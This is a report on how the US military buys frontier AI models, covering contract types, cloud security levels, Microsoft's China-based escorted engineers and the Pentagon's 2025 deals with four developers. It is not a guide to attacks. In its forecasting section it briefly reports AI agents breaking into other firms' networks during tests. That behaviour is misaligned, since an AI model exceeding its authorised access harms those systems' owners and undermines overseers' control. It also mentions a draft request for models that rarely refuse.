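# Defence procurement of frontier AI and the security risks of AI developers

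## How armed forces buy AI models, and which security risks a developer carries

In defence procurement of frontier AI, armed forces and intelligence agencies buy general-purpose AI models from the companies that train them. Companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are called frontier developers. A developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Armed forces mostly want the models that the public already uses, or close variants of them, so a weakness in the developer's systems or organisation can become a military weakness. A military contract can also strengthen or weaken the developer's own security. It may bring security rules, vetted staff and government help, but also hurried approval, extra copies of the weights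 and more determined spies. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

### Buyers and routes

Several parts of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, buy AI. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The armed services also buy AI. The same announcement (CDAO, 2025) described an Army workspace for language models that runs on software from Ask Sage, a firm that gives officials access to several companies' models. Intelligence agencies have their own procurement processes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them and the Pentagon 120 days to revise their processes so that they can get the newest models quickly and from several vendors.

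A developer can supply a model to these buyers directly, or an intermediary can build it into a product or cloud service that the military already uses. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit of Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). When a model comes through an intermediary, the Pentagon may have no contract with the developer, and any promises the developer has made are to the intermediary. Some firms can fill both roles, such as Google, which trains models and runs a cloud. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release on deals of May 2026, lists Google alongside model developers such as OpenAI and Reflection, cloud companies and the chip maker NVIDIA.

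The most visible result of the direct route is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial models on unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The platform had 80,000 users at launch, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about 3 million.

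### The contract

An ordinary Pentagon contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement. These supply standard clauses on competition, costs and audit, and the supplement adds clauses on protecting defence data and reporting cyber incidents. An other transaction agreement is a binding deal outside that system. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) defines it largely by exclusion, as an agreement that is not a procurement contract under the regulation, a grant or a cooperative agreement. NASA pioneered the form after 1958, and Congress extended it to defence research in 1989 and later to prototypes and production. It is meant to attract companies that would otherwise refuse government terms, including many technology companies.

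Officials and the company negotiate the agreement from scratch, so it includes a clause on cybersecurity or access to the model's weights only if someone asks for one. Fiscal and property laws generally still apply, as the Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) explains, and so do the rules on procurement ethics. The governing statute, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, also requires a written determination by a senior official for a prototype expected to cost more than $100 million, and 30 days' notice to Congress above $500 million.

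An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office GAO, examine the company's records. But the statute exempts companies that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the preceding year, which may well include software firms new to defence. Once a company has won a prototype agreement in competition and completed the work, the Pentagon may also award it the production work without another competition.

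GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the department's software acquisition pathway. GAO warns that they can reduce accountability, and found that ten of the 18 weapon programmes it examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly to see costs more clearly. This evidence concerns money and weapons, not AI security. The agreements guarantee no minimum security terms, but a careful official could write in stricter ones than any standard clause contains.

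### From the developer's servers to a classified network

Security rules also apply to the computer system that runs a model, whatever the form of the contract. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, according to how sensitive their data is and how much damage a loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

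| Stage | Data | Setting | Where a copy of the weights sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | None of the Pentagon's | Public internet | Servers the developer owns or rents |
| Level 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Cloud shared with ordinary customers | Possibly the same servers |
| Levels 4 and 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Mostly clouds for government users | Government section of a cloud |
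| Level 6 | Up to Secret | Dedicated machines on the military's Secret network | A separate copy inside that network |
| Level 7 | The most highly classified | Outside DISA's guide | A separate copy inside a closed network |

The last column follows from the architecture, not from any published contract, because a model can run on a network cut off from the internet only if its weights are there too. Whoever operates the machines has physical custody of that copy, and the operator can be the developer, a cloud company or the government. The War Department release names the companies and the two classified levels but not who keeps the weights. The status of Level 7 is unclear, since Breaking Defense calls it a "semi-official term" and DISA's guide goes no higher than Secret.

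A newly released model needs two approvals before a military unit can use it at a given data level. First, an accredited outside assessor tests the service's security controls, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation, a finding that the service is secure enough to host data at that level. Then the unit that wants to use the model grants an authority to operate, a formal acceptance of the risk to its own data. The provisional authorisation covers one service, not the company that sells it. An application on another firm's cloud inherits that cloud's controls but still needs its own approval. This arrangement favours intermediaries, because much of the security assessment of their clouds is already done. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its authorisation as a reusable certification that shortens the customer's own assessment.

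At level 6, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must also clear the contractor's facility for classified work, and the contractor's staff there need personal clearances. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a service at this level, Azure Government Secret, which cleared US citizens operate from three regions more than 500 miles apart.

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot hold a facility clearance until it has agreed to measures that keep the foreign party away from classified work, such as a board of cleared Americans that can exclude the owner. DISA also requires cloud providers to give six months' notice before a change of ownership, and reviews whether their authorisation should continue.

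These measures protect the place where the military uses the model much more than the place where the developer made it. DISA draws its boundary around the cloud provider and the service: networks, storage, computing platforms and, for a finished product, the application. When a developer hands its weights to an intermediary, the developer's training clusters and offices fall outside that boundary. The model can then answer questions about Secret documents on guarded machines while another copy of the same weights sits in an ordinary commercial data centre, where a thief would try to steal it instead.

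### Harm to the developer and harm through the developer

Officials tend to use the word "security" for two different problems. The first is harm to the developer. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model's weights, an intruder might get into the company's network, an employee might sell secrets, or someone might attack a data centre. The second is harm that reaches the customer through the developer. Someone might tamper with the model, or it might leak what soldiers typed into it or refuse a task. An agent, meaning a model that acts on computer systems by itself, might do more than its instructions allow. The company might also switch the service off.

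The White House memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment", which covers both a theft at the developer's headquarters and an outage on a warship. Its operative provisions distinguish more clearly between the customer's security and the developer's. One protects the customer by requiring agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable a model on which the military depends, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Another protects the developer by telling agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to guard American AI against theft and malicious distillation, the harvesting of a model's answers to train a copy.

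The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. If the Pentagon insists on a copy that the developer cannot switch off or change without permission, it no longer has to fear a sudden withdrawal of service. But there is then another set of weights to guard, and if the model turns out to have a dangerous fault, the people who understand it best may need permission and cleared staff to repair it. The two problems also overlap, because an intruder who alters the weights before delivery, rather than only copying them, harms the customer as well as the developer.

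People disagree about whether some of the customer's risks are risks at all. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests as a safety measure, while a commander may see the same refusals as a malfunction. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, describes the problem of leaks as a Catch-22, because a model with too little data is of little use and one with too much is a security threat.

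### How a purchase changes the risk

A purchase can affect either kind of harm through six factors: security requirements and money, government help, new access to the model and new copies of it, pressure for speed, the developer's value as a target, and the developer's incentives to report or hide faults. Each of the following cases is assessed against these factors.

The most obvious security gain from defence work comes from the requirements it imposes. A developer that wants level 6 work must submit to assessment and find cleared staff. Further rules may apply to its own systems, including the Pentagon's contractor certification scheme, CMMC, and proposed security levels for model weights. The gain from revenue is less certain, because the developer may be paid less than the contract's ceiling and may not spend the money on protecting its weights.

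Government help could matter more, because a private company cannot easily buy some of it. The help listed in the White House memorandum includes threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, assistance with vetting personnel, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. The memorandum refers to "willing" companies and does not make a defence contract a condition. Such help therefore counts as a benefit of a defence purchase only if the purchase led to it.

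New access can both increase and reduce security risks. Each closed network needs its own copy of the weights, and the memorandum also orders exchanges through which agencies share models across several such networks. Each copy brings administrators who could lose or steal it. For the customer, the risks of official access should be compared with those of what staff would do without it. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, argued that employees had probably been using AI on their home computers, and that an official platform gave them somewhere safer to experiment. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from the Special Operations Association of America, reports her view alongside some staff members' worry that what they type might end up in the commercial models. Her argument is a good one for unclassified work, but it does not show whether the developer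 is safer.

Pressure for speed is well documented. A strategy memo of January 2026 makes it a primary buying criterion that the latest models can be in military use within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. DISA issues its guide under a Pentagon instruction, so the board may well be able to waive parts of the ladder described above. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that obstacles in authority to operate, testing and contracting now count as "operational risks". Speed matters because soldiers who wait a year for approval use worse tools, or unapproved ones. But a short deadline also leaves assessors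 less time to find faults and rewards the developer that ships first.

It is harder to measure how much a defence contract adds to a developer's value as a target. A military customer gives foreign intelligence services another reason to break in, because they might be able to tamper with what American forces use. But frontier developers were already valuable targets before they had any defence work. Attributing an attack to a contract would require evidence that the contract was part of the attacker's motive.

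Under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including those on reliability and control, and any waiver lasts at most a year. This gives a supplier with a large contract a reason to keep an embarrassing fault quiet, particularly if rivals are waiting to replace it. The cloud rules reduce that incentive somewhat, since DISA calls revoking an authorisation an extreme measure and undertakes to work with the provider on a repair first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 also has the National Security Agency set up a review of the most advanced models before their public release, so that developers can fix flaws in time. Submission is voluntary, but a company that hopes to sell to the same government may find it hard to decline.

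## Microsoft's engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

Microsoft's "digital escort" programme began about a decade before the Pentagon signed its agreements with frontier developers, and it concerns the cloud that models run on rather than the models themselves. On 15 July 2025 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems operated by Microsoft. American staff with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervised the engineers remotely and entered their commands for them. This arrangement allegedly gave someone in China a chance to learn how the Pentagon's systems worked or to insert harmful code. The reporters had spoken to a serving escort and several former Microsoft employees, some of whom were named, and later obtained the company's security plan. Microsoft confirmed the arrangement but denied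 that it was unsafe.

### A citizenship rule and a way round it

When federal agencies moved their data from their own servers to commercial clouds, the cloud companies' employees took over the maintenance. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft, however, had engineers all over the world, with large operations in India, China and the European Union.

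Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials on this question, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said the labour costs would have made the move too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort arrangement, said it let Microsoft get to market faster. Microsoft began using escorts around 2016.

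To start a job such as installing an update or changing a firewall, an engineer in China filed an online request, or ticket. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal cloud. Microsoft used this escort system for sensitive but unclassified data at impact levels 4 and 5, some of which directly supports military operations.

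Many escorts worked for staffing companies, not for Microsoft. One company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Its January 2025 job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and it listed some technical skills as "nice to have".

A clearance is a judgement that someone can be trusted with secrets, and a person can hold one without being able to read code. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, gave the example of a script called "fix_servers.sh" that was actually malicious, and said that escorts "would have no idea". To catch it, an escort would have to read the script line by line and know the system well enough to predict what each line would do. The serving escort was confident that someone would eventually notice a harmful update,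 but did not know whether they would notice before it did damage.

According to Erickson, escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. Escorts could do that without much technical skill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal standards, had already recommended escorts for uncleared or foreign staff who repaired computers on government premises. But its guidelines called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared.

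The engineers' work also exposed them to details of how the federal cloud was built, which could be useful to a spy even if the engineers never sent a harmful command. Even an honest engineer could become a risk. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services.

Several people had raised concerns before the press did. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed the idea before its launch. The serving escort had complained to Microsoft repeatedly, most recently in April 2025. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline, and his complaint reached DISA's inspector general. The inspector general's office interviewed him and three others, closed the case that August and referred the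 information to DISA's management. Schiller also believed that Microsoft was working with the Chinese government, but ProPublica found no proof of this.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft's main defence was that it had described the escorts to the government and the government had approved them. ProPublica checked this claim against the security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. Microsoft described the escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access". It wrote that a screened operator would escort staff who had not passed its background screening when they needed access to the government cloud.

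Microsoft did not mention China in the plan, or disclose that the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad and that the escorts might be contractors from a staffing company. An official who read the passage could easily have assumed it referred to American engineers waiting for background checks. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had used similar wording in earlier filings going back years.

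DISA reviewed and accepted the plan, but few people there seem to have understood it. When ProPublica first asked about digital escorts, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found none who knew of the practice. The agency acknowledged it only after Microsoft had told the reporter which document to ask about. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of it either. He blamed the company but also called the situation a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

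Microsoft hired and paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to help with such questions, as the federal process requires. Microsoft said that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign. A former Microsoft employee claimed that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos vehemently denied. The evidence does not settle that dispute, but it shows that an assessor can confirm that escorts exist without anyone asking whom they escort.

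Microsoft has a reasonable case on some points. It disclosed escorted access, and DISA approved it. The company said it trained the escorts, checked requests through a separate internal review called Lockbox, and used automated code reviews to look for vulnerabilities. Nair, who considered the remaining risk minimal, added that audit logs recorded activity on the system. Crowley had argued to federal officials that the cloud should not be treated differently from other suppliers' software, because those suppliers could not guarantee that only US citizens had written it. The comparison is partly fair, but buyers can test a finished product before installing it, whereas an escort enters commands on a live system.

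The disagreement is largely about the meaning of "access". Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and DISA agreed that escorted experts only advised authorised administrators. On that reading, Microsoft complied with the citizenship rule because only Americans entered commands. But the rule was meant to keep foreign nationals away from sensitive systems, and an engineer whose escort cannot judge the advice has nearly as much control as if they entered the commands themselves. The arrangement therefore left much of the danger in place.

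### The Pentagon's response

On 18 July, three days after the first report, Microsoft said that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. The same day, according to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. He also signed a memorandum (Department of Defense, 2025) that does not mention Microsoft or escorts. In it, he ordered the chief information officer to have all information technology the Pentagon buys, including cloud services, checked for supply chain attacks, with further guidance due within 15 days. He told the under secretary for intelligence to review how cloud providers vet their staff and guard against insiders.

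Two senators found gaps in the Pentagon's rules. Senator Tom Cotton, in *Cotton to Hegseth* (2025), complained that existing guidance allowed non-citizens to access the department's systems, and called for a ban on that access even under a US citizen's supervision. Senator Jeanne Shaheen (2025) pointed to a law she had written in 2018 that requires contractors to disclose when a country that poses a cyber threat has asked to see their source code. The Pentagon did not propose a rule to implement it until November 2024, and she asked Hegseth when the rule would be final.

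In late August Hegseth reported his initial findings in a video. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, he said the department had stopped using Chinese nationals to service its clouds, and he ordered all its software vendors to find and end any Chinese involvement. He announced a third-party audit of the escort programme, at no cost to taxpayers, and a separate investigation into whether the programme's staff had harmed the code in the Pentagon's cloud systems. He also said the programme had been designed to comply with contracting rules, which supports part of Microsoft's defence.

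The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" but did not release it. ProPublica explained that such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to termination of the contract if the supplier does not fix the problem. By then Hegseth's office had backed away from his statement about foreign engineers from any country. It told ProPublica that escorted foreign staff who could view systems but not operate them might still be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work, depending on where they came from.

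In September, the Pentagon changed its security guide for cloud providers to allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its clouds, according to ProPublica, and to require their escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also keep logs that identify the worker and the escort, state their countries of origin and record the commands. These changes address the skills gap and the vague disclosure. Escorting is still allowed, but the need for technically qualified escorts removes some of the savings that made it attractive to companies.

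Congress put the ban into law in December 2025, as part of the annual defence policy act. The act requires the defence secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect access" to the Pentagon's cloud systems, as ProPublica reported. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a guide for contractors, adds that the ban applies even if a US citizen supervises the person, and that the Pentagon must review its existing cloud contracts for violations. The act rejects the narrow reading of "access" on which the escort system relied, at least for these countries. The secretary had to brief Congress by June 2026 and must do so annually for three years after that. In response to the act, the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit in March 2026 (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing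 Environments by Contractors*, 2026).

No public evidence shows that anyone used the escort system to spy on the Pentagon or sabotage its systems. Harry Coker, a former CIA and National Security Agency executive, wondered whether it might explain some past intrusions but offered no example. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails. The federal board that investigated the theft blamed security lapses at Microsoft, and its report did not mention escorts. Coker and Sherman both sat on that board and did not recall it discussing them. The Pentagon later told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its own investigation had found anything. The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the escorts were best placed to notice one and often did not understand what they were typing.

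### Why the case matters for AI developers

The defence contracts led to this arrangement. Microsoft already relied on engineers around the world, and the Pentagon's rule required someone to watch their work and a recording to be kept. Microsoft's wish to win the business quickly and cheaply kept that safeguard weak. Once the practice became public, the same business gave Microsoft a strong reason to abandon it within days. A purchase can therefore improve a supplier's security, but in this case it did so only after journalists had told the Pentagon what to ask for.

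Microsoft is also one of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements on AI for classified networks, and its Azure cloud hosts models from other developers, including OpenAI. A developer that sells through such a cloud is exposed to any weakness in how the host staffs its maintenance, and may know no more about that staffing than DISA did. If the model's weights are stored on the affected machines, a harmful command could put both the weights and the customer's data at risk, although ProPublica's reports do not allege that this happened. The risk is probably lower on classified networks, because DISA said that escorts worked only in "select unclassified environments" and Microsoft says that US citizens with security clearances operate its cloud for Secret data.

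A developer that maintains its own model for the Pentagon could face a harder version of the staffing problem. Only a few researchers may understand a new model well, and some of them may be foreign nationals or lack clearances. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to clear anyone, so the developer might be tempted to have a cleared employee install whatever an uncleared colleague has prepared. A skilled escort can check a script by reading it, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. The new requirement for technically qualified escorts would therefore provide less protection for model updates than for ordinary repairs.

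The December law may not cover this problem either, because it governs access to the Pentagon's cloud, not to the machines on which a developer trains its models. Congress wrote the provision on "indirect access" with maintenance engineers in mind, so a lawyer would have to stretch it to argue that someone who shapes a model gains such access to every network on which the model later runs.

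## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the two sides agreed to share a great deal of information, whereas the Pentagon had known too little about how Microsoft maintained its cloud. The Pentagon can brief the companies on its missions and plans. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the dangers of their own future models. These exchanges leave each side holding sensitive material about the other. The forecasts also create a conflict of interest, because the companies profit if the Pentagon buys more and sooner.

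### What the Pentagon bought

CDAO announced the four awards on 14 July 2025, but OpenAI's agreement had begun on 16 June, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called the awards indefinite-delivery contracts, a standard type that lets the government order as much as it needs. But Anthropic described its own award as a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes, and HigherGov lists OpenAI's as the same type. The difference matters because other transaction agreements leave the security terms to negotiation.

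The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and CDAO wanted models that could work as agents. In public, OpenAI stressed cyber defence and administrative work, such as improving health care for service members and analysing procurement data. Google offered its own AI chips and a version of its cloud disconnected from the internet, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. The prototypes later became the basis for the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

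The $200 million attached to each agreement is a ceiling, and public records show far less committed to OpenAI. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, and HigherGov still showed a total of about $2 million at the end of March 2026. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI earned more, $3.5 million, from a contract to train Cyber Command's staff. An extra $2 million would not buy much protection for a frontier developer's weights, though the Pentagon may also have paid for classified work that does not appear in public databases.

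OpenAI probably valued the agreement more for the access and possible later work than for the money. HigherGov lists the award as competed, so OpenAI could win the production work without another competition if it completes the prototype. HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as just under $2 million, but the Pentagon announced it as $200 million, so it is unclear whether the agreement passes the $5 million threshold for congressional audits.

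### The released documents

The Intercept, an American investigative news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages and published its findings in September 2026, and the group posted the documents on its own website. They include the four original agreements, later amendments and one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. The government had not yet released the equivalent contracts with the other companies.

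Officials heavily redacted many of the pages. As the project grew, they added new deliverables, the things a company must hand over, but blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but those documents do not include the two companies' classified-network deals.

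The documents may not exactly match what the parties signed. The Pentagon released a version of an OpenAI amendment that asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". Both parties then said it was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The evidence for the information-sharing provision is stronger, because it appears in all four agreements and nobody has disputed it. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check its quotations against the posted documents.

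Congress has had trouble getting such details too. Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, complained in her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon was putting AI on classified systems while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

### What the companies may receive

The information-sharing provision allows the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. It does not show which of these, if any, the Pentagon has shared. The Intercept quotes no assessment of how such sharing affects the companies' security, so the effects can only be inferred.

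The test data consists of what the agreements call benchmark datasets, which are sets of tasks, usually with a way to score the answers. A spy who stole one from a developer would learn what the Pentagon wants models to do and, if the developer had stored its results alongside, where the models fail. Anyone who knows the questions can also train a model to answer them, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will do on new tasks. A developer could do this by accident if the questions got into its training data. The Pentagon could guard against this by keeping some of its test questions to itself.

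The mission briefings pose a staffing problem. The Pentagon offers them to "inform development / release of technologies", so they are most useful to the people who decide how to train and release models. If a briefing is classified, researchers without a clearance cannot attend, and a cleared colleague who attends instead cannot tell them the secrets afterwards. As with Microsoft's escorts, the cleared person may lack the necessary skill.

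Clearances also benefit the developer. The government investigates the people who hold them, and officials can give cleared employees warnings that they could not give to anyone else. A developer that learned how a foreign intelligence service was targeting AI companies could look for the same methods on its own network. This may be the provision's largest security benefit, but it is uncertain because the clause refers to threats to the military's operations and does not commit the government to warning the companies about threats to themselves. However, cleared employees would become more attractive to foreign spies.

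Unclassified material may be easier to steal, since a developer could keep it on its ordinary systems. An adoption plan might name the military commands that will get a model first and what they will use it for. An intruder could combine the plan with emails, meeting notes and test results to work out which model is worth tampering with. The Intercept quotes no clause requiring the companies to protect the Pentagon's data or their own weights, or to report cyber incidents, although one may exist under the redactions or in passages it did not quote.

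Anthropic also announced plans for prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models that it would train further on military material. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told DefenseScoop that this could expose the data. A model can retain parts of its training data, and an unauthorised person might recover them by studying its answers, without breaking into wherever the documents are stored.

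If she is right, the fine-tuned weights need as much protection as the most sensitive document used to make them. A developer should keep the military version separate from its commercial products, with its own access controls and preferably its own staff. Anthropic already made separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov. Separate models keep military data away from the public, but a thief who stole a fine-tuned version would get much of the commercial model's value and perhaps some of the military's data.

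### What the Pentagon receives

All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and advice on how to use them. They also promised feedback on the Pentagon's adoption strategy, so that it could deliver AI and expand its use "to meet the warfighter's needs". Under its agreement, for example, Google is to "inform" the frontier AI strategy of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the wider Pentagon.

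The companies also brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, case studies, and where they expect the technology to go. These briefings could reveal commercial secrets, because developers use their newest models internally long before the public hears of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills that the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company briefed the Pentagon on such a model before announcing it, officials would know about a capability that the company's rivals and foreign governments did not.

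With that early notice, Pentagon officials could start repairing weak military software before an attacker had a comparable model. But the company's plans would then also be in the Pentagon's files, and the company cannot control who reads those. Someone who broke into the files would learn what was coming and perhaps which developer to attack next. That would be much less serious than a theft of the model's weights, but a company that feared it might keep its briefings vague.

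The Pentagon would learn little from these briefings about a developer's own security. The topics that The Intercept quotes concern the models and their future, not how the developer vets its staff, who can copy its weights, or whether anyone has broken into its network. The companies may discuss these things in classified meetings or under redacted clauses. If not, officials could know a model's test scores in detail without knowing who has access to the machines it was trained on. DISA was in a similar position with Microsoft's escorts.

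Joint exercises could fill part of that gap. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined crisis. If the crisis were the theft of a model, for example, both sides might discover that nobody knew who could shut the model down at night. The companies could then fix a problem they might never have noticed on their own. The notes from the exercises would need careful protection, because they would list weaknesses that had not yet been fixed.

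Google agreed to the additional duties of briefing the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings, and leading several seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon has good reason to ask for Google's help, because a company with worldwide networks can see attacks that the military cannot. But the classified briefings require cleared staff, and an intruder who obtained the briefings could learn which hacking methods Google had detected and switch to others.

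None of these exchanges gives the Pentagon a copy of the weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the AI office that preceded CDAO, told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared them, because the government could then do much more than query a model from outside. An Anthropic official told the outlet that the company does not share its weights, though this does not rule out a copy on a closed network that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. The other three companies did not answer the outlet's questions. Withholding the weights protects Anthropic from theft of a government copy, but it also limits what government testers can learn about the model.

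### Forecasting the risks of one's own product

The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with upcoming models. The contracts' justification, quoted by The Intercept, is that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, so they can help the Pentagon understand the risks of the next models or features, avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the dangers.

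A developer that has used a model internally for weeks has seen failures that no outsider could know about, and it knows what it plans to train next. If the Pentagon refused to hear from developers until independent experts had tested the finished product, it would learn of some dangers months later than necessary.

The same companies also want to sell the Pentagon the product. A developer that predicts a serious fault in its next model gives the Pentagon a reason to wait or to buy from a rival. It loses much less by warning of a danger that makes the purchase seem urgent, such as a foreign army adopting AI first. The information-sharing provision widens this conflict of interest because the companies also comment on the Pentagon's adoption strategy, so they advise on both how dangerous the product is and how fast to adopt it. This can distort a company's advice even if the company doesn't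 lie, because it can choose which risks to study and its staff may sincerely believe that the product is safer than it is.

Khlaaf makes a similar objection. She told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". She called self-reporting a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", because lives would depend on the companies' own judgement of the risks. She also questioned whether companies whose AI agents had recently broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to help design safeguards.

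Her argument about the conflict of interest is stronger than her argument about which risks are real. Many researchers take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously for reasons unrelated to sales, and a claim can be true even if a developer benefits from it. But a commander deciding whether to use a model next month mainly needs to know how often it invents facts, whether it leaks data and how easily an attacker can mislead it. A developer could sincerely forecast distant catastrophes without answering those questions. The break-ins are mixed evidence, because they show that developers failed to control their models but also that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes disclose embarrassing faults.

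The Pentagon has some checks on slanted forecasts. It hears from four competitors, each with a motive to point out failures that are more common among its rivals. Officials can also compare a company's old forecasts with what happened. Competition helps less with forecasts about the pace of adoption, because all four companies gain when the Pentagon buys more AI. The Intercept's reporting includes no forecast made under the agreements, so there is no public evidence that any company has misled the Pentagon.

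CDAO may have been poorly placed to challenge the companies' advice. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office still had key posts unfilled in June 2025, and that there were rumours the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with others. It also observed that managing a major AI contract would help CDAO survive. If so, the office had its own reason to want the project to go well. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of new military systems.

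### What independent testing would add

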